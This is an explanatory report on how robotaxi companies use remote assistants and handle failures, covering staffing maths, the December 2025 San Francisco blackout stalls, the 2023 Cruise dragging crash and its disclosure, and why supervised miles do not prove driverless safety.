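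Hans, who works for Vay, and Adamy analysed 14,292 km of training drives by 25 remote drivers, with a safety driver in each car. The safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 km. Most of these mistakes were minor, such as being about to run a stop sign, and only two carried a significant chance of damaging the car. The rate fell steeply over each remote driver's first 400 km and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy left out interventions caused by technical faults, so the figures don't show how often the connection or equipment failed.

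### What the remote driver can't feel or see

Vay's drivers found braking the hardest part of the job. Of the 19 who answered a questionnaire, 11 called it a challenge, mainly because they couldn't feel the car slowing and found distance and speed hard to judge. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) lists late braking for signs and for lights turning red among the mistakes that made safety drivers step in.

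Vay tries to replace some of the sensations a remote driver misses. The steering wheel pushes back, outside microphones pick up traffic noise, and the screens show the car's acceleration and predicted path. Cameras still make distances harder to judge and limit the view to the sides.

Vay's drivers are at the controls for the whole trip, so they know what has just happened on the road. A worker who joins a stuck robotaxi doesn't, and has to build up what psychologists call situation awareness. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes three steps, in which the worker notices the relevant things in the scene, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. Someone who has watched the street for two minutes can predict much better than someone who has just joined, and replaying the video to catch up takes time.

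Researchers have mostly measured how long people need to take over by timing drivers inside the car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the interval from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action on the controls. This underestimates the time needed, because a person can grab the wheel before understanding the scene. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites eye-movement evidence that drivers who have taken control still need more time to take in all the relevant objects. A remote worker probably needs even longer, because they can't feel the car move and see the scene only through cameras.

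If a remote worker needs ten seconds after connecting before they can act, a car at 25 mph will travel 112 metres in that time, so the worker can't rescue it from an emergency. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), which draws on interviews with experts, sets out a safer order. The car alerts the worker while it is stopping. The worker connects, studies the scene, and takes control only once the car has reached a safe state, usually a standstill. The ten-second delay then means a short wait for the passenger, unless the car has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing.

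## How many cars one remote worker can support

Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Waymo has published enough for an outsider to estimate how many cars each remote worker covers. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any moment and put its fleet at 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars per agent on duty.

The figure is misleading because at any moment many of those cars are parked, charging or in a depot, where they seldom need advice about the road. Mileage is a better guide. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour, averaged over day and night. Assuming the cars average 15 mph, including waits at lights, about 1,600 of them are on the move at any moment, or 23 per agent. At 10 mph there would be 34 per agent, and at 20 mph there would be 17.

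On a Saturday evening most of the fleet may be out, so the ratio could climb above the average, back towards 43 cars per agent, unless Waymo schedules more agents. The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, so fewer are free for ordinary questions.

Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of agents, although its weekly mileage had grown by about half by late November. If 70 agents were still on duty, each would cover about 33 moving cars. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, so the team may not have to grow as fast as the fleet.

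### How many requests a team can handle

The ratio alone can't tell anyone whether 70 agents are enough. That depends on how often the cars send requests and how long each one takes:

busy agents = moving cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

Suppose each of the 1,600 moving cars sends one request an hour that an agent has to answer, and each answer takes 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour. Then 1,600 × 1 × 1/120 comes to about 13 busy agents out of 70. Other assumptions give very different results:

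| Situation (invented numbers) | Moving cars | Requests per car per hour | Time per request | Busy agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary hour | 1,600 | 1 | 30 seconds | 13 |
| Harder questions | 1,600 | 1 | 2 minutes | 53 |
| Power cut in one city | 500 | 30 | 30 seconds | 125 |

Requests arrive at random, so a company needs more agents than are busy on average. If cars send requests independently, the number of busy agents rarely exceeds the average by more than three times the square root of the average. For an average of 13, about 24 agents would nearly always be enough. With four times as many cars, the average would be 53 and about 75 agents would be enough, which is only about three times as many. This is a good reason to share one pool of agents across all cities.

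This reasoning fails when one event makes many cars send requests at once. In the last row of the table, 500 cars in a city with a blackout each need an answer every two minutes, so the company would need 125 agents to keep up.

With only 70 agents, the queue would grow until new requests slowed down, because a waiting car doesn't reach the next dark signal. Seventy agents can give 140 answers a minute, so each of the 500 cars would get one every 3.6 minutes instead of every two, and would spend the extra 1.6 minutes waiting. At any moment, about 220 cars would be stopped in the queue, in addition to the 70 whose requests the agents were handling. If the junctions were so jammed that each answer took a minute, the average wait would be 4.6 minutes, and about 325 of the 500 cars would be in the queue.

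Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every agent in the world is serving cars in one city. Cars elsewhere would be waiting in the same queue.

Robotaxis can also block one another, as Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out after the San Francisco power cut described below. If the car in front is stuck, answering the request from the car behind won't get it moving. Agents may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is hard for a system that handles each request separately.

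### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Most of the timeline comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Waymo (2026) wrote one. The city's transport agency wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

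| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From noon | Some signals fail. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts sending cars back to depots because some of its own sites have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote agents rise far above the usual number |
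| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stuck cars to the city reach their peak |

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the software also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that the car may go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days and that the check had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but by evening the requests were arriving faster than the agents could handle them.

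Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, gave much the same explanation at a city hearing in March, according to The Voice of San Francisco. He blamed the scale of the blackout and the software's caution at fully dark junctions. Nightfall may also have contributed, since the surge began at about sunset.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under the CPUC's rules as needing outside help, an average of nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, confused the number of stops with the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Waymo says that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and that it can't always tell whether a car needed help.

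After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. In the other cases, which the San Francisco County Transportation Authority puts at 63, someone had to go out and move the car, though some of those cars were parked out of the way.

Waymo logged about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day across California in the third quarter of 2026, when its fleet was larger. If those filings use the same two-minute definition, the power cut caused nearly as many stops in part of one city in eleven hours as the whole state had in a normal day.

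### The effect on emergency crews

Waymo's hotline for emergency services had its own queue, separate from the cars' requests. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had little time to spare, because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo directly.

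The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A stopped Waymo car delayed one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA believes this is an undercount because its staff were busy with other things, but it says it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand, while the city had records of at least four.

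Cars remained on the streets after the service was suspended. Those with riders finished their trips, because Waymo's protocol was to get people to their destinations. The others had to park or return to a depot, often through the same dark junctions. That would explain why the city's reports peaked after 5:55 p.m.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there the reason the signals are dark. Jain told the March hearing that cars can then cross intersections without contacting an agent (Wang 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA says Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

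These changes reduce the number of requests per car in the formula and let managers react sooner. They are a better remedy for a power cut than hiring, since no company would keep 125 agents on standby for a blackout. The drawback is that during a blackout the cars will now rely on the software alone, and Waymo introduced the confirmation check because the software might be wrong about a junction.

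The remedy also works only for dark signals. An earthquake could block streets, bring down phone networks and darken signals at once, and cars would send many kinds of requests. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors, who are the city's legislators, when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who led the hearing, wanted the company to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies.

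Waymo called the outage a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, who heads George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, disagreed in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), saying that California "loses power all the time". Koopman called it an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Their criticism is fair because Waymo could have estimated the effect of a large blackout in advance. It knew how many cars it had in the city, how many agents it had, and that dark signals could trigger requests.

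### The Fourth of July

Heavy traffic caused a second mass stall after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco's Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

*Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) mentions several other causes of the jam, including a larger crowd than the city had expected, much of which came by car. Uber blamed Waymo for some key obstructions in a letter to the city, but the two companies compete for riders. Lurie took the matter up with the state, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026).

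More remote agents would not have helped a car with a flat battery. It needs a tow truck, which has to get through the same traffic. To prepare for a night like this, a company would have to keep cars away from the event, make sure nearby cars had enough charge, and station recovery crews close by.

California's DMV used to learn of such stalls from the news and social media, according to the California State Assembly. Since April 2026 it has required companies to report every immobilisation and state whether several of their cars were involved at once. A car counts as immobilised only if a person has to retrieve it or drive it away, so at most about 63 of the 1,593 stops in December would count. The new data will therefore leave out most of the delay that such a blackout causes.

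### How often cars need help

Outsiders could check a company's staffing if they knew how often its cars request help, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Aurora's Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies and that the company is confident in its approach. Tesla skipped the question and cited trade secrets, and Nuro said that details could create security risks.

May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly and that comparisons between companies could mislead without a standard way of counting. Waymo said disclosing the rate would let competitors track its engineering progress. It also called the raw number of requests immaterial, since few end with an agent's answer. In the same letter, Waymo listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although it had given the number of agents and the size of the fleet.

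Senator Edward J. Markey's staff replied that the public needs the rate to judge how autonomous the cars are, especially Tesla's, because Tesla's staff may drive the cars remotely. Markey promised a bill that would include reporting requirements when he announced the findings (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

May Mobility's concern about comparisons is reasonable, but a common definition would solve the problem, and the CPUC has already written one for long stops. The commercial harm argument looks weaker. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled in the power cut, citing trade secrets. Waymo published the figures three weeks later.

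Still, the rate of requests would be a less reliable measure of autonomy than Markey's staff suggest, because a car that sends more requests may simply be more cautious. More useful figures would be how many requests agents actually answer per thousand miles, how often an answer changes what the car does, and how long the slowest 1% of requests take. The last figure would give the best warning that a team is close to its limit.

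The only comparable figures are old and come from Cruise. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had to assist its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, said the cars were getting remote help 2 to 4% of the time. At 15 mph, the first figure means three to six sessions an hour. The second means 72 to 144 seconds of help an hour, so the two are consistent if a typical session lasted about 24 seconds.

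At Cruise's rates of remote assistance, Waymo's 1,600 moving cars would have kept 32 to 64 agents busy. At the higher rate, an ordinary evening peak would have been too much for a team of 70, so Waymo's cars probably needed less help than that in early 2026. The public figures are not enough to work out how much less.

### The rest of the workforce

Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or roughly 300 full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and training. Those hours come to less than two minutes for each of the 400,000 rides. Human drivers would work about 267,000 hours to cover the same four million miles at 15 mph, so remote assistance takes less than a twentieth of the labour it replaces.

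Waymo could therefore double the team at a modest cost, about 90 cents a ride, assuming an agent costs $30 an hour. But most of the extra staff would have nothing to do on a normal day, so it may make more sense to train other employees to step in during an emergency.

Remote assistance is also a small part of the workforce. Waymo says it brings hundreds of jobs to the cities it serves, for mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and the professional drivers who test its technology. For *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots, where the work includes cleaning up riders' messes. If each of 3,000 cars needs half an hour of charging, cleaning and inspection work a day, the total is 10,500 hours a week, nearly as many as the whole remote assistance operation works. Depot work grows with the number of cars, and cleaners can only work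 on cars in their own city.

A human driver also does many small jobs that somebody else must do in a driverless car, such as waking a sleeping rider. Waymo's rider support team contacts passengers when a trip is interrupted, and riders can call the team from the car. But emergency services have had to do some of this work. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, a passenger who was on his way home from a party when Los Angeles firefighters opened the car door to ask if he was all right.

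Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said at the March hearing that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's stalled cars. Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied on the crews too much. One idea discussed at the hearing was to pay workers from services such as DoorDash, a food delivery company, to help with stalled cars.

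If depot work, recovery and rider support together took two hours per car per day, they would add 42,000 hours a week. Remote assistance would bring the total to about 54,000 hours, or a fifth of what the drivers would have worked. On these assumptions, removing the driver still saves most of the labour, though the company has to weigh that saving against the cost of the cars, their sensors and the software.

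The saving depends on not needing someone to watch each car. If every moving car had its own remote supervisor, the company would need all 267,000 hours again, plus the hours worked at the depots. Even with one supervisor for every three cars, supervision would take about 89,000 hours, more than all the other work combined.

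## What the car does when it cannot continue

A company can run its cars without watching each one only if the cars can deal with their own failures. At level 4, the automated driving system must handle the fallback as well as the driving, so when something goes wrong it has to choose where and how to stop.

### Reasons to stop

Some triggers are faults in the car. A camera may lose its calibration, or mud may cover a lidar. A program may crash or fail one of its own checks, as Pony.ai's did. A car that loses its mobile connection can still drive but can't ask for help, so a problem that an agent would have solved in seconds may end the trip.

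Sometimes the car cannot continue even though nothing is broken, because the software can't find an acceptable way through the scene. A collision is the hardest case to handle, since it can damage the sensors and change the surroundings at the same time.

The response depends on what the car can still do. Cruise (2024) published two outside reports on its crash of October 2023, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's report includes the scale that Cruise used to rank faults:

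| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A minor fault that doesn't affect driving | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the roadside, parks and turns on its hazard lights |
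| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while a backup system steers it away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brakes quickly to a stop in its lane |

Each step down the table inconveniences other people more because the car can't be trusted to travel as far. A car with a weak sensor can usually reach a side street. A car that can't detect what is ahead should stop at once, even in a bad place, because going any further risks a collision.

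### Why a stopped car may not be safe

States 3 to 5 all end in a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that J3016 requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the remaining risk doesn't have to be small.

The risk of stopping in a lane can be large on a freeway. Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. At 65 mph a car covers 58 to 87 metres in that time and needs about 60 more to stop under hard braking, a total of roughly 120 to 150 metres. Low-beam headlights often don't show an unlit object that far ahead, so a robotaxi stopped in a freeway lane depends heavily on its hazard lights.

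Stopping on rail tracks is especially dangerous because a train can't steer around the car and may need hundreds of metres to stop. A car can avoid most stops on a crossing by waiting until there is room on the far side. But if its main system fails halfway over and its backup can only brake in lane, it could still stop on the tracks. A sensible backup would roll clear of the rails first, which requires it to have the crossing's position stored or to detect the rails itself.

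At a fire, the best place to stop depends on where the crews need to work, which lane markings don't show. Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that driverless robotaxis had run over charged fire hoses, dragged fallen power lines along the street and stopped where they blocked emergency vehicles. A charged hose is full of water under pressure, so a car parked on one can cut off the supply.

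### Backup systems

In an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. If the power steering or brake assistance fails, the driver can still steer and brake by using more force. A robotaxi needs a machine to do these jobs.

Self-driving taxis usually handle component failures through redundancy, meaning a second component can take over. A second computer monitors the main one and takes control if it stops responding. It can run much simpler software because it only has to drive for a minute or so. In one common design, the main computer continually sends it an updated path to a safe stop, so it already has a usable plan if the main computer fails. The car also needs a second way to apply the brakes and a second steering motor. The main and backup sets need separate power supplies, or one dead battery would disable both. Waymo has described backups for computing, braking, steering and power in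 its public safety reports.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the two sets must be independent. Suppose a main computer fails once in 10,000 hours of driving. In a fleet of 1,600 cars driving around the clock, one would fail about every six hours. If the backup is equally reliable and has to work for one minute, it has a 1 in 600,000 chance of failing in that time, so a car would lose both computers about once in 430 years. But if one in every thousand main computer failures has a cause that also disables the backup, such as a shared software bug, a car would lose both about every 260 days.

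A backup can also fail unnoticed while it is not in use, so the car has to keep testing it. That is why Cruise's scale included faults that did not yet affect the driving.

Redundancy protects against broken parts, but it does little when every part works and the software's model of the scene is wrong, as happened in San Francisco.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. an empty, driverless Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the kerb. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. Exponent timed what followed from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

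| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7.9 seconds before | With the light now green for the cars, a woman steps onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against the signal |
| 5.3 seconds before | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in it |
| 4.7 seconds before | She pauses in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
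| 0.8 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| Impact | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 seconds after | The car stops for less than a tenth of a second, then pulls forward |
| 5.8 seconds after | The software registers a mismatch between the wheel speeds and starts to stop the car |
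| 8.8 seconds after | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi came to rest with a rear wheel on the woman's legs, and she survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, and that the Cruise car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the Cruise car could have avoided contact by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that point. The Cruise car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would cross the Cruise car's path.

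Koopman adds that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing, while the Cruise car accelerated because it predicted that the pedestrian would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right for the car's own lane, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected.

### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based partly on what the car had hit and partly on where the impact was on the car. A frontal collision with a person was supposed to trigger an emergency stop. After a less severe collision, the car was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane to clear the road.

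The software located the impact using the woman's tracked position just before contact. By then she was so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the car's side. It therefore recorded a side impact and had the car pull over.

The car had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but that made no difference because Cruise's collision rules treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person. The car's mistake about her location was the error that mattered.

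The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed where it was, but its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't treat the spot as a place to stop. According to Exponent, the car would probably have stayed still if the software had had either the correct impact location or a correct map.

The rule was meant to reduce risk, but it caused a second set of injuries because the software applied it to an inaccurate description of the scene. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a second computer running the same rules on the same data would also have pulled over.

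The car had other evidence of where the woman was. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them. It had also been tracking a pedestrian a few metres away who then disappeared. A human driver who had seen someone thrown in front of the car and felt a bump would have looked before driving on.

A check designed for a different problem finally stopped the car. The woman's body held back one of the wheels, and the software classified the difference in wheel speeds as a fault in the car. Without that check, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

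Koopman proposes keeping the car still after a collision until the position of every nearby person is clear, including anyone who might be underneath, and waiting briefly for a remote assistant. He suspects that public anger over stranded Cruise cars had pushed the design towards moving quickly. Waiting would only have blocked a lane on a 25 mph street at half past nine at night. It would be more dangerous on a freeway, so the rule can't be the same everywhere, but uncertainty about where people are should matter far more than uncertainty about where to park.

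### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to a Cruise employee's notes from the following week, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car moving to the side. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either assistant.

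By design, they connected only after the car had made the decision that needed human judgement. The dragging ended less than four seconds later, so they had almost no chance to understand the scene and intervene.

Cruise and its contractors had time to call the emergency services, but Koopman found no sign that they ever did. A bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash. When rescuers arrived, they used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

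Information about the crash also reached Cruise's staff slowly and incompletely. The first short videos the car sent ended before it dragged the woman. Cruise initially graded the crash as minor and didn't raise it to the most serious level until about two hours later. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it.

### What the regulators were shown

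More than 100 Cruise employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise staff planned to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". They didn't mention the dragging in meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, and connection problems probably kept those officials from seeing the video properly. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly and discussed the dragging with Cruise.

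Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, although staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting had noted it as the "biggest issue". Cruise showed journalists a video that ended at the impact, and kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately, even after its leaders knew that it had not.

Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors had hired, blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence didn't establish intent to deceive. The firm interviewed no regulators and couldn't determine which video the DMV had seen. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

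The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. The chief executive resigned, other employees who had dealt with regulators left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) mentions a settlement of roughly $10 million with the victim and a fine from California regulators.

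IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, counts this crash as one of two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes. In the other, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. The collision alone might not have shut down Cruise's programme. But the pullover showed that the car could make an injury worse, and the company's silence about it gave officials a reason to distrust everything else it told them.

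### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica just after dropping off a passenger in front of her school. NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last vehicle and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once in its lane. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

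The car waited there until the remote assistant had called 911 and directed it to the kerb, so Waymo's car and staff did the two things Koopman had wanted from Cruise's. This case was much easier, though, because the girl had got up and walked away in plain view. The collision doesn't show what a Waymo would do with somebody trapped underneath. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the agency's investigation, lists the car's response after the impact among the subjects to examine.

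Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Under hard braking, the car would have had to react about 0.3 seconds sooner than the human driver to produce that difference in speed, which is plausible for a computer.

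In the comparison, the human driver is also going 17 mph when the girl appears. Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier during a chaotic school drop-off, or taken another street. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes his benchmark as a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the surroundings, which is a stricter standard than an attentive driver who reacts fast.

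Waymo's own figures support the objection. For equally hard braking, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and ending speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. So if the car had been doing 15 mph when the girl appeared and had braked just as hard, it would have stopped before the point where it hit her. The 15 mph limit ended 40 feet before the crash site.

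That doesn't show what a typical driver would have done. Plenty of people drive past schools at more than 17 mph, and the girl might have run into the side of a slower car. Police said she crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard on duty, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. But drivers slow down near schools because children cross where they shouldn't. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day, the crossing guard, the other children and several double-parked vehicles.

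In the Axios article, Cummings, the George Mason University researcher, asked Waymo to release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she came into view. If the car's cameras recorded her getting out, that would weaken the company's claim that she appeared suddenly.

### Cars that stay where they stop

Most failed trips injure nobody, but they leave a car in other people's way. In a January 2023 letter to the state, quoted in the California State Assembly paper, San Francisco's transportation authority wrote that unplanned stops in travel lanes had lasted from minutes to hours. The reported stops were mainly on downtown streets, bus and cycle routes, and streets with many serious crashes. The authority thought the true number was much higher, because most reports came late at night, when few people are around to notice.

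Later that year, activists began stopping cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. California's new immobilisation reports must state whether the car was on rail tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas introduced new rules after robotaxis blocked first responders.

Bystanders often don't know whom to call. Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman who, in May 2026, filmed two Waymos that sat through ten green lights in front of her before she called 911. The headline gives the wait as 50 minutes. Ten signal cycles usually take 10 to 20 minutes, so the video is better evidence of a long blockage than of a 50-minute one.

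If remote advice can't free a car, or the car is damaged, someone has to go and drive it or tow it away. Cruise's local support crew reached the October crash in 10 to 15 minutes. That is quick for a recovery crew, but a fire engine blocked by the car would still face a long wait.

Sometimes a working car can't leave because its rider is asleep. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there, about one every three days, according to Insurance Journal's *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (2026). Remote staff check the cabin cameras and speak to the rider through the speakers. If the rider doesn't respond, company protocols often require a 911 call.

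Sleep, drunkenness and a diabetic emergency can look the same to remote staff watching on a screen, so they have good reason to call emergency services, and the crew that responds has to assume the worst. Waiting too long is also a risk. Los Angeles firefighters woke Ditto Kasendar nearly an hour after the end of a six-minute ride. Kasendar was only asleep, but a passenger who had collapsed would have gone without help for that time.

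## Why supervised driving does not prove driverless ability

A car can have an excellent record under supervision while its software is still unfit to drive alone, because safety drivers correct so many of its mistakes. A safety driver in the Cruise car of October 2023 would almost certainly have stopped after the impact and got out to look. A safety driver in a Waymo stuck at a dark traffic signal would have driven on.

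Tesla's customers had driven more than six billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, by October 2025, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). At its December shareholder meeting, Tesla said that cars using its driver assistance have one-ninth as many major crashes as the American average, according to 财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Both figures describe software and a human driver working together.

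### What a supervisor hides

Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles, and the person at the wheel catches 99 out of 100 of them. The crash rate is then

crashes per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share the supervisor misses = 1/10,000 × 1/100

or one crash per million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put the American rate at 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or about one every 530,000 miles. So the supervised car appears to crash half as often as human drivers do. Without the supervisor it would crash every 10,000 miles, about 50 times as often as they do.

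Very different software can produce the same record:

| Dangerous errors by the software | Share the supervisor catches | Crashes with the supervisor | Crashes without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 99% | 1 per million miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 90% | 1 per million miles | 1 per 100,000 miles |
| 1 per million miles | None | 1 per million miles | 1 per million miles |

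An outsider who sees only the crashes can't tell these three cars apart, although one has software 100 times as good as another's.

The example overstates the real gap in two ways. Some uncorrected mistakes do no harm, for instance because the other lane happens to be empty. And some crashes will happen with or without a supervisor, who can do little about another driver running into the back of the car at a red light.

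### How many clean miles are enough

Even without a supervisor to hide errors, a test has to be very long, because serious crashes are rare. Suppose a car drives N miles without one. If its true rate is r crashes a mile, the chance of getting through all N miles cleanly is e^(−rN). Statisticians usually reject a rate if it would give the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't reject is therefore the one for which

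e^(−rN) = 0.05, which gives rN = ln 20 ≈ 3, or r ≈ 3/N

This is the rule of three. After N miles with no event, the rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence.

California now requires 50,000 test miles with a driver before a company can test most kinds of car without one, according to the California State Assembly paper. Covering that distance without a crash shows only that a car crashes no more than once every 16,700 miles, so its crash rate could still be 30 times the human rate.

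Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which would take 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 mph 12.5 years. By the same method, a single death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's driverless fleet reached about 270 million miles only in late 2026, six years after its public launch.

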